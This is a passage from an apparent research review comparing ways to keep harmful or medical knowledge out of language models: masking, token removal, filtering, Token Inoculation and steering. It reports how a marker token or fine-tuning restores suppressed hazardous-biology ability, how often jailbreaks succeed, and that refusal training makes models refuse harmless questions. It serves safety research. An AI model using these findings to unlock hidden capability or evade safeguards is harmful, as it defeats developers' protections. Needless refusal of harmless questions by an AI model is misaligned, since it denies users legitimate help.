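The other four answers are less clear. Asked about lung cancer, the masked model mentions smoking, while the removal model recommends regular lung cleaning. Asked about diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, the masked model gives sensible advice about diet and exercise for diabetes, while the removal model talks about therapy in general. In both cases the masked model has connected a medical word with everyday words that often appear near it, as we would expect if readable text leaves usable knowledge. But it also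 calls an arterial thrombus, a kind of blood clot, an infection of the heart and liver, while the removal model comes closer by describing a disease that involves poor blood flow. With only one answer per question, these differences could easily be due to chance.

### Comparing masking with removal

Masking and removal use the same labels, including the mistaken ones, so if the masked model is closer to medical ability, the most likely reason is that it read the text. The largest reported gap comes from the fine-tuning attacks, in which the masked model caught up with the baseline on less text than the removal model needed.

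The masked model and the removal model can learn different things from the same label errors. For example, the classifier might label only the first word of "Botulism often comes from home-canned vegetables" as medical. Both models are then trained to predict "home-canned vegetables". The masked model has "botulism" in its input, so it can learn the connection. The removal model has a placeholder instead, so it can learn only that something often comes from home-canned vegetables. A masked model therefore learns more than a removal model from each medical phrase that the classifier misses. A better classifier should narrow this gap, although harmless words will always carry some information about the medical words beside them.

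The placeholders complicate the comparison because they degrade the context for harmless words and because the removal model is not given intact medical sentences until it is tested. Part of its high loss on medical text could come from this unfamiliarity rather than from missing knowledge. One could check this by training another masked model with placeholders replacing an equal number of randomly chosen harmless tokens. If that model also did worse on medical text, the broken text would explain part of the difference.

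Glarou and Jaggi give some idea of how much removal harms performance. They compared it with document filtering in models of about one billion parameters, with each method dropping 20% of the tokens, and measured the loss on correct answers to test questions. The numbers below are increases in that loss over the unfiltered baseline.

| Condition | Medical questions | Biology questions | General questions |
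|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Token removal | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |

Removal did more than twice as much damage to medicine, but also to biology. Damage to medicine was about three times damage to biology under either method. Some of the harm to biology may come from broken sentences, and some from biological terms that the classifier mislabelled as medical. These results are less favourable to token filtering than Rathi and Radford's comparison. They varied the share of tokens filtered from 3% to 50% in models of 521 million parameters, and found that token filtering consistently did less harm to biology for the same harm to medicine.

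### Reasoning from scattered text

Rathi and Radford support their warning about masking by citing research on out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses information from its training text that isn't in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots. The models could then answer as one of those chatbots would, without having seen examples of its answers. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained a model on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code. The model worked out which city it was, although no single training example was enough to identify it.

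If models can combine clues in this way, a filter that hides a fact may fail when enough permitted text points to it. This is probably a bigger problem for masking than for removal, because a masked model can attach the clues to the actual word, while a removal model is given the same placeholder for every missing term.

The evidence is still indirect, because both experiments trained the models to predict the text that carried the clues. The experiments show that a model can combine scattered clues it has learned this way, but neither tested whether it can combine clues it has only read.

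### Reproducing masked text

Some privacy experiments come closer to testing this view, because they check whether models can reproduce text that was excluded from the training loss. Tyagi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on computer code containing 100 invented private values, such as usernames and account numbers, each repeated to appear 100 times. They then gave the model most of a value and counted how often it could supply the rest, allowing for small errors.

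| Treatment of the private values | Values recovered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.3% |
| Loss masking, automatic labels | 2.3% |
| Loss masking, and values hidden from later tokens | 4.0% |
| Loss masking, exact labels | 0% |

The third row compares masking and removal in a way that needs no placeholders. The experimenters blocked the model's attention to the private values, so it couldn't use them to predict anything. This gave no extra protection. They ran this condition once and the others three times, and the difference between 2.3% and 4.0% is only one or two values.

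They also tested masking on harmless habits of coding style, such as ending every statement with a semicolon. With exact labels, masking reduced the share of tasks in which the model showed the habit from 23.6% to 1.0%. Kosireddy and Lucas likewise judge masking highly effective at stopping a model from memorising chosen text.

The results are less reassuring for longer text. Developers who fine-tune a model on questions and answers often mask the loss on the questions. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) measured how many training questions each of two models could reproduce almost word for word, using two datasets of mathematics and coding problems with about 5,000 examples each.

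| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | Questions masked | Nothing masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, OpenMathInstruct | 0.51% | 1.19% | 1.84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenMathInstruct | 0.36% | 0.93% | 2.31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AceReason | 0.34% | 0.61% | 1.19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AceReason | 0.00% | 0.61% | 1.90% |

In all four cases, the model with masked questions falls between the other two. Masking prevented much of the reproduction, but about 30% to 50% of the increase remained. The numbers are small, and the smallest increase is little more than a dozen questions.

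The increase may come from training on the solutions rather than from reading the questions. Worked solutions often repeat the problem before solving it, so the model could have learned parts of the questions by learning to write the solutions. Training on solutions also makes a model more familiar with the kind of problem in the dataset, so more of the problems it invents will match real ones by chance. A run with the questions deleted would show how much of the increase these two effects explain, but Furukawa and Oprea don't report one.

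If reading does explain part of the increase, the model plausibly learned from masked mathematics questions, but mostly not from masked private values, because a masked token affects training only through the later words it helps to predict. A solution depends on almost every detail of the question, whereas hardly anything later in a program depends on the digits of an account number, so learning them would hardly improve the model's predictions. Medical text is more like the mathematics questions, because a diagnosis affects much of what follows it, including many words that a classifier would leave unmasked. The same is true of a dangerous procedure, so the good results on passwords and account numbers may make masking look safer than it would be for dangerous knowledge.

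## The view that the knowledge should stay and its expression be controlled

Developers use both loss masking and token removal to produce a model that can't write the harmful text. Some researchers think this is the wrong goal for a model that has to answer questions in a sensitive field. Such a model must tell dangerous questions from harmless ones on the same subject, and Lee and colleagues argue that it does this more precisely the better it knows the dangerous answers. They would let the model learn everything, including how to write the harmful text, and then control when it writes it.

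### Less toxic text, weaker recognition

The view began with research on toxic style. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text. In the toxicity experiments, they scored each document with Perspective API and deleted those above a threshold. The strictest threshold removed 39% of C4, a widely used collection of web pages. They then fine-tuned each model to classify offensive and hateful statements, and tested it on new ones.

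Stricter filtering made the models write less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it. Fine-tuning on labelled examples didn't close the gap in recognition. On every dataset, the best recognition came from an inverse filter, which deletes the least toxic documents. Recognition improved even though this filter also shrinks the training set, by about 8% for C4. This suggests that strict filters don't weaken recognition merely by leaving a model less text to learn from.

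Longpre and colleagues advised developers to prioritize a model's ability to recognize toxic text during pretraining, because they could reduce its toxic output later with other methods. They didn't test how well those methods would work on a model that had read more toxic text.

### More toxic text, easier detoxification

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, ran that test. They started from a geometric idea about how models store concepts. A network can represent a concept as a direction in its hidden states, but it has more concepts to store than dimensions to store them in, so the directions overlap. Write v_i for the direction of concept i, scaled to length 1. The entanglement of the concept is its largest overlap with any other:

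E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j ≠ i

At an entanglement of 0, the hidden state can be pushed along a concept's direction v_i without disturbing any other concept. At 1, the concept shares its direction with another one. In a tiny transformer that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than common ones, and adding examples of the rare patterns reduced the difference. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model that has read little toxic text may store toxicity in a direction that overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, and suppressing it would damage them too.

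For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained the OLMo 1B architecture from scratch on about 20 billion tokens of C4. They added posts from the forum 4chan in shares from 0% to 25%, while keeping the amount of clean text the same. To test how easily toxic and non-toxic statements could be separated inside the model, they fitted a linear probe to each attention head (a component of a transformer that brings in information from earlier positions), using 8,960 statements that people had rated for toxicity. Probes on the model with 25% 4chan text were on average only about one percentage point more accurate than probes on the model with none. But the 4chan model had more heads with very high accuracy, and the detoxification method the researchers used next relies only on the best heads.

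That method, inference-time intervention, finds the direction of toxicity in the 30 most accurate heads and shifts their outputs away from it while the model writes. The table compares the model trained only on clean text with the one trained on 10% 4chan text, which gave the best results. Toxicity is the Perspective score (0 to 100) for the models' continuations of prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about demographic groups. The last two columns give the loss on ordinary web text, which rises if a treatment damages the model.

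| Treatment | Toxicity, clean text only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean text only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.12 | 29.07 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.86 | 27.45 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

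The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model before treatment and less toxic after every treatment, though only slightly after supervised fine-tuning. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than the clean one, so comparing them at equal strength is a little unfair to the clean model. But on ToxiGen, the 4chan model was less toxic with weak steering than the clean model was with strong steering, and weak steering did much less damage. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage under weak steering was smaller, 20.09 against 24.83. Above 10%, toxicity after steering began to rise again.

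These results are encouraging for a company that runs its own model but discouraging for one that publishes the weights, because whoever runs the model decides whether to steer it, and without steering the 4chan model is the worse of the two. Resistance to adversarial prompts also depended on steering. Without it, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean one, a difference that could be due to chance.

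Li and colleagues also trained their models to predict the 4chan posts, and did not test masking the loss on them. Wang and colleagues found that a model gets better at recognizing toxicity even when the loss on toxic text is masked, so reading the text without being trained to predict it may be enough for that part of the benefit. Nobody seems to have tested whether such reading also makes it easier to steer the model away from toxicity.

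*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI systems affects models' behaviour, supports keeping toxic content in training data so that models learn to represent bad outputs. But it says filtering probably remains important in some deployments, and suggests combining it with rewritten discussions of AI misbehaviour and extra examples of good behaviour.

### Marking the hazardous text

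Applying the same reasoning to dangerous knowledge goes a step further, because toxicity is a matter of style. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) partly did this in *Safety Pretraining*. They inserted a tag into the pretraining text to flag harmful passages, then had the model avoid continuations in which it expected the tag to appear. Together with filtering, rewritten versions of harmful pages and examples of refusals, this cut the success rate of attacks on a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 38.8% to 8.4%. The tag was only one of these measures, and most of the others reduced the model's exposure to raw harmful text or taught it to decline.

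Lee and colleagues go further with a method they call Token Inoculation. It builds on inoculation prompting, in which developers deliberately draw out a bad behaviour during training under an explicit prompt, so that the model ties the behaviour to the prompt and doesn't show it otherwise. Token Inoculation uses an invented marker token instead of a prompt, and works in four steps:

1. The developers score each sentence for hazard. They take one group of sentences about laboratory manipulation and another about clinical medicine, turn every sentence into a vector, and draw an axis from the clinical average to the manipulation average. A sentence's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and this axis.
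2. They continue pretraining an existing chat model on 5,000 documents about hazardous biology, mixed with ordinary text, and put the marker in front of every sentence that scores above 0.15. About 40% of the sentences in the hazardous documents qualify.
3. They fine-tune the model on 2,000 hazardous questions with the marker placed just before the answer, so that it learns to give the answer. They also include 500 of the same questions without the marker, each paired with a refusal, and about 7,000 harmless examples.
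4. They leave the marker out when they serve the model to users, so it refuses.

Loss masking sets l_i = 1 for the hazardous words, whereas Token Inoculation sets l_i = 1 only for the marker. A model trained with Token Inoculation therefore learns to predict every hazardous sentence as usual, and its safety depends on the link between the marker and the answers.

Wang and colleagues had already objected that earlier methods of this type that use control tokens still teach the model to produce the harmful text before suppressing it, and that someone who has the weights can manipulate the control signal.

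### Better refusals than refusal training

Lee and colleagues compared their method with others on five open models, chiefly Qwen2.5-14B from the Chinese company Alibaba. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test, and harmless knowledge with parts of MMLU. To combine safety and usefulness in one score, they took the fraction of hazardous accuracy that a method removes, S, and the fraction of accuracy on harmless virology questions that it keeps, U:

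S = 1 − W/W₀, U = V/V₀, score = 2SU/(S + U)

W and V are the accuracies on WMDP-Bio and virology after treatment, and W₀ and V₀ are the original model's accuracies. Token Inoculation lowered W from 79.2% to 17.9% and V from 53.6% to 48.2%, so S is 0.77, U is 0.90 and the score is 0.83.

| Method (Qwen2.5-14B) | WMDP-Bio accuracy | MMLU accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 79.2% | 79.7% | – |
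| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% | 0.831 |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% | 0.421 |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% | 0.688 |

Refusal training alone used the same refusals and harmless examples as Token Inoculation, but not the hazardous answers. It suppressed hazardous answers best, but made the model much less useful because it began to refuse harmless questions too. Including the hazardous answers in training therefore seems to help the model stay useful. Token Inoculation had the highest average score on all five models, but its lead was not always clear. On Microsoft's Phi-4, it scored 0.794 against 0.761 for refusal training, whose results varied widely between runs.

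An accuracy of 17.9% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model has learned the answers but refuses to give them, and the test counts refusals as incorrect.

Multiple-choice answers are single letters, so the researchers also asked open questions, with one run per method. For hazardous questions, three language models judged whether a response contained practical detail that could help someone create a biological hazard.

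| Method (open questions) | Hazardous questions refused | Responses with hazardous detail | Virology questions refused | Virology questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.5% | 45.0% | 0.0% | 34.3% |
| Token Inoculation | 87.9% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 29.5% |
| Refusal training alone | 94.7% | 3.5% | 48.2% | 21.7% |
| RMU | 0.4% | 13.8% | 0.0% | 24.7% |

RMU's results support making a model refuse rather than forget. The unlearned model hardly ever refused and was usually wrong, but a wrong answer to a hazardous question can still contain hazardous detail. Token Inoculation was not best on every measure. It let through more hazardous detail than refusal training alone, and the inoculated model still refused almost a third of the harmless virology questions.

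### Does knowing more make refusal more selective?

The strongest claim in the paper is causal: the more a model knows about the hazardous subject, the better it separates hazardous questions from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues define refusal selectivity as

1 − (share of virology questions refused) / (share of WMDP-Bio questions refused)

This is 0 for a model that refuses both kinds equally often and 1 for a model that refuses only the hazardous kind. On the open questions above, it comes to 0.66 for Token Inoculation and 0.49 for refusal training alone.

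To test the claim, the researchers varied the share of hazardous training questions that came with a correct answer, from 30% to 100%, and left everything else the same. They trained 25 models this way and kept 24. Models with more correct training answers scored higher on WMDP-Bio when the marker was present. Models that scored higher there also refused more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54, and 0.68 in a smaller version with long written answers.

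The model's hidden states just before each response suggest a reason. The states for hazardous and harmless questions overlapped heavily. With refusal training alone, the boundary for refusal ran through this overlap, and the model refused 97 of 166 virology questions. With Token Inoculation, the boundary moved to the edge of the hazardous group, and the model refused 33. The researchers interpret this to mean that a model that has learned the answer to a question can base its refusal on that answer, and not just on the subject.

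The experiment shows that accurate answers in the fine-tuning data help, but it is weaker evidence that a model needs hazardous knowledge to refuse well. Every run began with a model that already knew most of the answers, and the runs at the low end then learned wrong answers to as many as 70% of the training questions. A model that has learned contradictory things about a subject differs from one that never learned it. Comparing the two would require a model trained on filtered data, which the experiment did not include.

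### A reply from models that never learned the subject

Rathi and Radford tested refusal in filtered models. They fine-tuned each of the 1.8-billion-parameter chat models from their medical experiments to refuse health questions from HealthSearchQA and answer ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested the models on new questions of both kinds.

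The token-removal model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered baseline, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. This is evidence against the claim that a model has to know a subject to refuse questions about it.

| Condition | Medical questions | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | Refused about twice as often as the baseline | No notable increase in refusals |
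| Loss masking | Refused slightly less often than the baseline | Not refused |
| Document filtering | Refused only slightly more often than ordinary requests | Many refused |

Document filtering may have failed partly because of the form of the refusal. When the researchers trained the models to output a single refusal token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model refused few ordinary requests and came closer to the baseline on medical ones. Token removal still performed clearly better, and masking matched the baseline.

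Rathi and Radford argue that this doesn't contradict the findings on toxicity. Toxic text is made of familiar words, so a model has to judge how those words are used. A model trained without medical tokens has a much easier task, because it only has to tell material it has seen from material it hasn't.

This would also explain why masking gave no advantage. The masked model had read all the medical words as context, so they weren't new to it as they were to the removal model. If this explanation is right, the refusal experiment is weak evidence that a model retains something from masked text. The masked model answered medical questions very badly, yet it responded to refusal training much as a model that knew medicine did. The evidence is weak because many things affect how readily a small model learns to refuse.

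The reply rebuts the broad claim that refusal requires knowledge, but it doesn't settle the narrower claim about precision. Medical questions differ greatly from everyday requests, whereas hazardous biology is close to harmless virology, and Token Inoculation was designed for the second case. Rathi and Radford themselves say that filtering doesn't allow fine control within the filtered domain, because a model to which all of medicine is unfamiliar has trouble telling one part from another. A fairer test would train the removal model to refuse medical questions and then count how many biology questions it also refuses.

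A failure to refuse is also more dangerous when the model has knowledge of the subject, because its answer may be correct. A model that never learned the subject is more likely to produce nonsense, so its developers can tolerate more failures.

### The knowledge remains in the weights

Token Inoculation leaves the model's hazardous ability intact. When Lee and colleagues put the marker back at the start of the answer, the model scored 80.4% on WMDP-Bio, slightly above the original model's 79.2%. Without the marker, it scored 10.1%. Further refusal training against jailbreaks didn't remove the ability either. With the marker, the model still answered 43.6% of open questions correctly, about the same as the original.

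Ordinary users can't easily exploit this. During training, the marker came directly before the answer, where only the provider's software can write, and typing it into a question made the model refuse slightly more often. Someone with the weights also controls that software and could exploit the marker without fine-tuning the model. The researchers therefore limit their claims to models that a company serves without publishing the weights, and say that an open release would need additional defences that act on the weights.

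Rathi and Radford doubt that such defences are robust enough yet, and consider filtering the safer option for now. They concede that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use knowledge, and suggest that a company with closed models could offer a filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The company wouldn't need to train the capable model from scratch, because most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training and it could add the dual-use material back later at a reasonable cost. Filtering also needs refusal training to support it, since a user can put the missing information into the prompt.

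## What probes of hidden states show

Wang and colleagues treat a good probe score as a sign that a masked model understands toxic text. Someone worried about published weights could take the same score as a sign of latent capability, since a model that represents harmful text well might be close to writing it. How far a score supports either conclusion depends on how the experimenter fitted the probe and what they compared the score with.

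### Fitting and scoring a probe

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The experimenter gives the model a question and records its hidden states at the end of the prompt, before it writes anything. Each question gives 29 states, one for the input and one for each of 28 layers, and each state is a list of 2,048 numbers. A classifier with that many inputs can easily fit chance patterns in the data, so the experimenter first compresses each state to 16 numbers. They then fit a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on four fifths of the questions and test it on the rest, repeating this until every fifth has been the test set.

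The AUROC score that Wang and colleagues use depends only on how the probe ranks the examples. Suppose a probe gives three toxic comments the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless comments the values 0.5 and 0.2. The toxic comment has the higher value in five of the six possible pairs of a toxic and a harmless comment, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Using this probe to moderate comments would still require choosing a threshold. At 0.45, it would miss one toxic comment and flag one harmless one.

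### What a score has to beat

A model computes its hidden states from the text, so they can't hold information about the text that isn't already in it. *Excess Separability* (2026) draws on earlier work to conclude that a powerful enough probe can recover anything that follows from the input, so its accuracy means little without a baseline. Using only linear probes helps, but even a linear probe can learn that comments with certain swearwords tend to be toxic.

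One useful baseline is the same probe fitted on shuffled labels. If that probe also does well, it is memorising examples or exploiting some shortcut. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used this baseline on a task with two equally common answers. The real probes were right at least 99.97% of the time, while the shuffled-label probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, about what chance would give.

Shuffling the labels is too weak a check for probes that classify single words, because the same words appear in both the training and the test data. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) recounts that Hewitt and Liang (2019) instead gave each word a fixed random label. A probe can do well on these labels only by memorising them. Selectivity is the gap between a probe's score on the real labels and its score on the random ones.

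Experimenters can also shuffle labels in a way that rules out a known shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would let it recover an answer. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting position. The experimenters therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. On average, the real probes still beat the controls by 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

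The most important comparison for a probe of masked text is with a model that never read that text. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) shows how much this kind of comparison can matter. Its main probe used a 70-billion-parameter model's hidden states to predict which prompts would derail the model's responses, and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.866, where guessing scores 0.5. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a much smaller model that had never produced those responses, because the prompts that derailed the larger model were also more ambiguous. More than half of the main probe's margin over guessing could therefore have come from the prompts themselves.

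*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares probes of a trained network with probes of networks that have random weights. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics found apparent social reactions in a dead salmon. The researchers trained probes on the hidden states of BERT, an older language model, to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish the results at any layer from those for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Even a random network seems to preserve enough information about which words a review contains for a probe to work.

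Comparison with a random network is still too weak a test for harmful text, because training on clean text already teaches a model what most words mean. To isolate the effect of reading the harmful text, an experimenter has to compare a masked model with one trained the same way but without that text.

A sound claim about what a model represents needs probes at more than one layer. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, probe accuracy rose from 0.63 at the bottom of the large model to 0.74 at layer 20 and at least 0.83 from layer 36 onwards. Probing only the early layers would have underestimated what the model represented. A failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing, since it shows only that a linear classifier couldn't read it at that layer. When experimenters search every layer, the best score is partly luck, so they should choose the layer on one set of data and report its score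 on another.

### Medical words and medical subjects

Rathi and Radford used probes to test whether models trained on filtered text could still recognise medicine. They took about 2 million tokens from the papers and web pages on which they had trained their filter. For each model, they fitted a probe to label these tokens as medical or non-medical, trying different layers. The filtered models did only marginally worse than the unfiltered baseline, except for small token-filtered models, which were clearly behind. This gap closed as the models grew.

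This is poor evidence of medical knowledge, because the largest of these filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions. The models may only be distinguishing text they trained on from text they didn't, which is also Rathi and Radford's explanation for their refusal results. A probe that detects unfamiliar words will pick out most medical words without any information about what they mean.

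Some of the probes' success could also come from memorising individual words. "Catheter" is a medical word almost wherever it appears, and Rathi and Radford don't report a control with random word labels. This matters less for the comparison between models, since a probe on any of them could memorise words in the same way.

They then tried a harder task, using text on neurology and infectious disease from medRxiv, which hosts medical papers before peer review. Both subjects belong to the target domain, so the filters were meant to catch them. The models had 61 million parameters, the smallest size in the study, and the reported score is average accuracy after a search across layers. All the models were about equally good at telling these subjects from non-medical text, but the token-filtered models were substantially worse than both the baseline and the document-filtered models at telling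 the two subjects apart.

This result fits their explanation. If all of medicine is unfamiliar to a model, unfamiliarity can't help separate neurology from infectious disease. The document-filtered models had trained on some medical passages that their filter missed, which may be why they did better. The harder probe therefore seems to track medical knowledge more closely than the easy one, so it would be the better choice for detecting latent capability.

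One reason for caution is that the gap on this task might close in larger models, as it did on the easier task. Another is that it is unclear whether the probe classified tokens, as the main text describes, or documents, as the figure caption describes. A whole document offers many more clues to its subject than a single token.

The paper's text and captions give both results for "token filtering" without separating loss masking from token removal, which is a bigger problem for the question of masked text. The difference could greatly affect the result of the harder test. A model trained with token removal read the word "measles" only where the classifier missed it, so we would expect it to be bad at sorting diseases. A model trained with loss masking read the word wherever it appeared, often beside ordinary words that hint at infection. If the masked model also did badly, that would be evidence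 that reading alone leaves little organised knowledge, whereas if it matched the baseline, the worry about masking would be much stronger.

### Why the toxicity probe seems to disagree

Rathi and Radford studied a different question from Wang and colleagues, though the two sets of results appear to conflict. On Wang and colleagues' toxicity probe, the masked model did better than even the model trained to predict toxic text. Rathi and Radford's filtered models did slightly worse than the baseline on the easy task, and much worse on the hard one when the filter worked token by token.

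| | Toxicity probe | Medical probes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A nearly finished model that had read little toxic text | New models trained from scratch |
| What the experimenters changed | Added toxic text and masked the loss on it | Filtered medical text by masking, token removal or document filtering |
| Main comparison | No added toxic text | Training on all the medical text |
| What the probe classified | Whole comments | Tokens, or possibly documents in the harder test |
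| Layers probed | Last layer only | A search across layers |

The results seem to conflict mostly because the studies made different comparisons. Wang and colleagues tested what reading adds to a model that had done little of it, while Rathi and Radford tested what models lose when they aren't trained to predict text they would otherwise have learned to predict. A model could easily gain from reading a text and still fall short of one that also learned to predict it.

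That doesn't explain why the masked model beat the fully exposed one on toxicity. Probing only the last layer may have disadvantaged the fully exposed model. Wang and colleagues could test this by repeating the probe at every layer of their existing models.

The tasks also require very different amounts of knowledge. A model can recognise toxic comments or medical words without knowing much about either. Separating neurology from infectious disease requires it to group words by subject, and writing a competent treatment plan requires it to know the facts themselves and how they relate. Recognising a category is therefore weak evidence that a model knows much about it.

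Models with similar probe scores can also differ in ways that matter in practice. When Li and colleagues added 4chan posts to a model's training text, average probe accuracy barely changed, but the model became easier to steer away from toxicity.

### Reading hidden states as words

A linear probe can only test for a property the experimenter has labelled in advance. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead translated hidden states into words to see which hazardous concepts they could read from a model while it refused a request.

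The researchers trained two copies of the open model Qwen1.5 at each of three sizes. One copy went straight to safety training on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers. The other first trained on harmful answers to the same requests, then had the same safety training. The researchers repeated this three times per size. Afterwards, both copies complied with fewer than 0.5% of the harmful requests in a standard test, so their behaviour showed almost no sign of their different training.

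To read the state h(k, n) at position k and layer n, Yang and colleagues computed a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = U · norm(J_n · h(k, n))

J_n is a matrix that estimates how a small change in a state at layer n would change the final layer's state, averaged over ordinary text. The function norm is the model's final rescaling step, and U is the matrix the model uses to turn a final state into a score for each token. The result approximates what the intermediate state would contribute to the model's output.

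The researchers did this for 800 requests in eight hazard categories, at four points in each answer, and kept the 20 highest-scoring candidates each time. A language model that saw only the request, the hazard category and the candidate then rated whether the candidate named a concrete harmful concept relevant to the request. In a separate pass, it sorted the relevant candidates by role, so that words about recognising or preventing harm didn't count. The final measure is the average number of candidates per list that named a harmful goal or a means to it, across layers from 45% to 90% of the way through the model.

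The table gives the difference between the two histories, and how often each copy complied with harmful requests after the researchers trained it on 200 harmful examples.

| Model size | Extra hazardous candidates per list of 20 after earlier exposure | Compliance after 200 examples, no earlier exposure | Compliance after 200 examples, earlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.07 | 18.5% | 25.4% |
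| 4 billion | 0.11 | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| 7 billion | 0.07 | 43.3% | 47.3% |

The internal difference was small, about one extra hazardous candidate in every 9 to 15 lists. It was positive in most hazard categories at every size, but it depended on how the researchers translated the intermediate states. In a check on one training run per size, they left out J_n and applied the output matrix directly to those states. The difference then fell by more than half at the two larger sizes and vanished at the smallest. When they instead used the original model's J_n for both copies, the difference remained at every size, so it didn't arise merely from reading each copy through a different matrix.

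Human annotators confirmed 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms that the judge had rated as concrete, which supports the relevance ratings but not the sorting by role. The researchers read each model's hidden states as it wrote its own answer, so some of the difference after the first word could come from the wording of the two refusals.

The 4-billion-parameter model had the largest internal difference and also the largest gap in compliance after 200 examples. This fits the idea that hidden states can help predict later misbehaviour, but three model sizes are too few to establish it. After 1,000 examples, the compliance gap at 4 billion parameters had almost disappeared, while the gap at 7 billion was still nearly six percentage points.

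Yang and colleagues trained the exposed copies to write harmful answers, so their results don't show what a model retains from text it only reads. Their design would suit that question well if an experimenter instead compared the words that hidden states suggest in a masked model and in a model trained without the harmful text.

A negative result from such a test would be hard to interpret, because the method relies on the model's output matrix. The experiment with authors' names suggested that masking can make a model less likely to output the masked words, so a masked model might represent a harmful procedure in a form that doesn't translate into likely output words. A linear probe doesn't use the output matrix, so it would make sense to use both methods. Glarou and Jaggi also propose studying hidden states to find out whether training methods differ in how much unwanted knowledge they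 leave or in how the model organises it.

### From readable to usable

Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites Ravichander and colleagues (2021), who found that probes can score highly on properties a model doesn't need for its task. Amnesic probing is a more direct test. It removes the information from the hidden states and measures how the model's behaviour changes. If the behaviour stays the same, the model may still normally use the information, because other parts of the network can sometimes compensate for its removal.

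Amnesic probing of a masked model would probably show that the model uses the harmful words it reads, since training rewarded it for using them to predict the permitted words that follow. In the earlier example, removing information about "grey heron" should make "some fish" harder to predict. But this result wouldn't show that the model could write "grey heron".

A good probe score on a masked model is evidence that its hidden states contain information about the harmful text that a linear classifier can read. None of these experiments tests whether a masked model can use that information to write such text. Testing that requires training the model to write it.

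## How much fine-tuning restores the missing ability

Rathi and Radford tested their medical models this way, fine-tuning each one on articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, until its loss on unseen PubMed articles matched the unfiltered baseline's. Most of what we know about how well masking withstands fine-tuning in a published model comes from this one set of runs.

They also tested RMU, as an example of a method developers can apply after training. They ran it for 1,000 steps, with PubMed articles as the unwanted text and Project Gutenberg books as the text to preserve. The loss on medical text had begun to level off well before the end, so running RMU for longer would probably have made little difference.

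### Masking compared with filtering and removal

At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed the fewest fine-tuning tokens to match the baseline. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many, the masked model 3 times as many and the token-removal model 13 times as many.

| Condition | Tokens to parity (RMU = 1) | Relative to document filtering | Relative to loss masking |
|---|---|---|---|
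| RMU | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Loss masking | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Token removal | 13 | 8.7 | 4.3 |

Masking took twice as much medical text to undo as document filtering, even though the masked model had read all the medical text and the document-filtered model had read only the passages its classifier missed. This counts against the idea that reading alone brings a model close to the ability. The document-filtered model probably recovered sooner because it had trained to predict those passages in full.

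Undoing removal took about 4.3 times as much text as undoing masking, although both methods used the same labels. This supports the concern that letting a model read harmful text makes the missing ability easier to restore, and it is the best available estimate of how much resistance a developer gives up by doing so. It may overstate the effect of reading, because the removal model also has to adapt to medical sentences without placeholders.

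Restoring the ability takes about eight times as many fine-tuning tokens after removal as after document filtering, and about twice as many after masking. Masking therefore gives somewhat more resistance than document filtering, but much less than removal.

Rathi and Radford report each ratio without an error range, and the smaller ratios may be imprecise. Each of their fine-tuning steps used 40,960 tokens. Glarou and Jaggi, who copied this step size, found that a document-filtered model of about one billion parameters reached parity after two or three steps. If Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model was equally quick, it and the masked model could differ by only a few steps. The 13-fold ratio is too large to be explained by rounding to whole steps.

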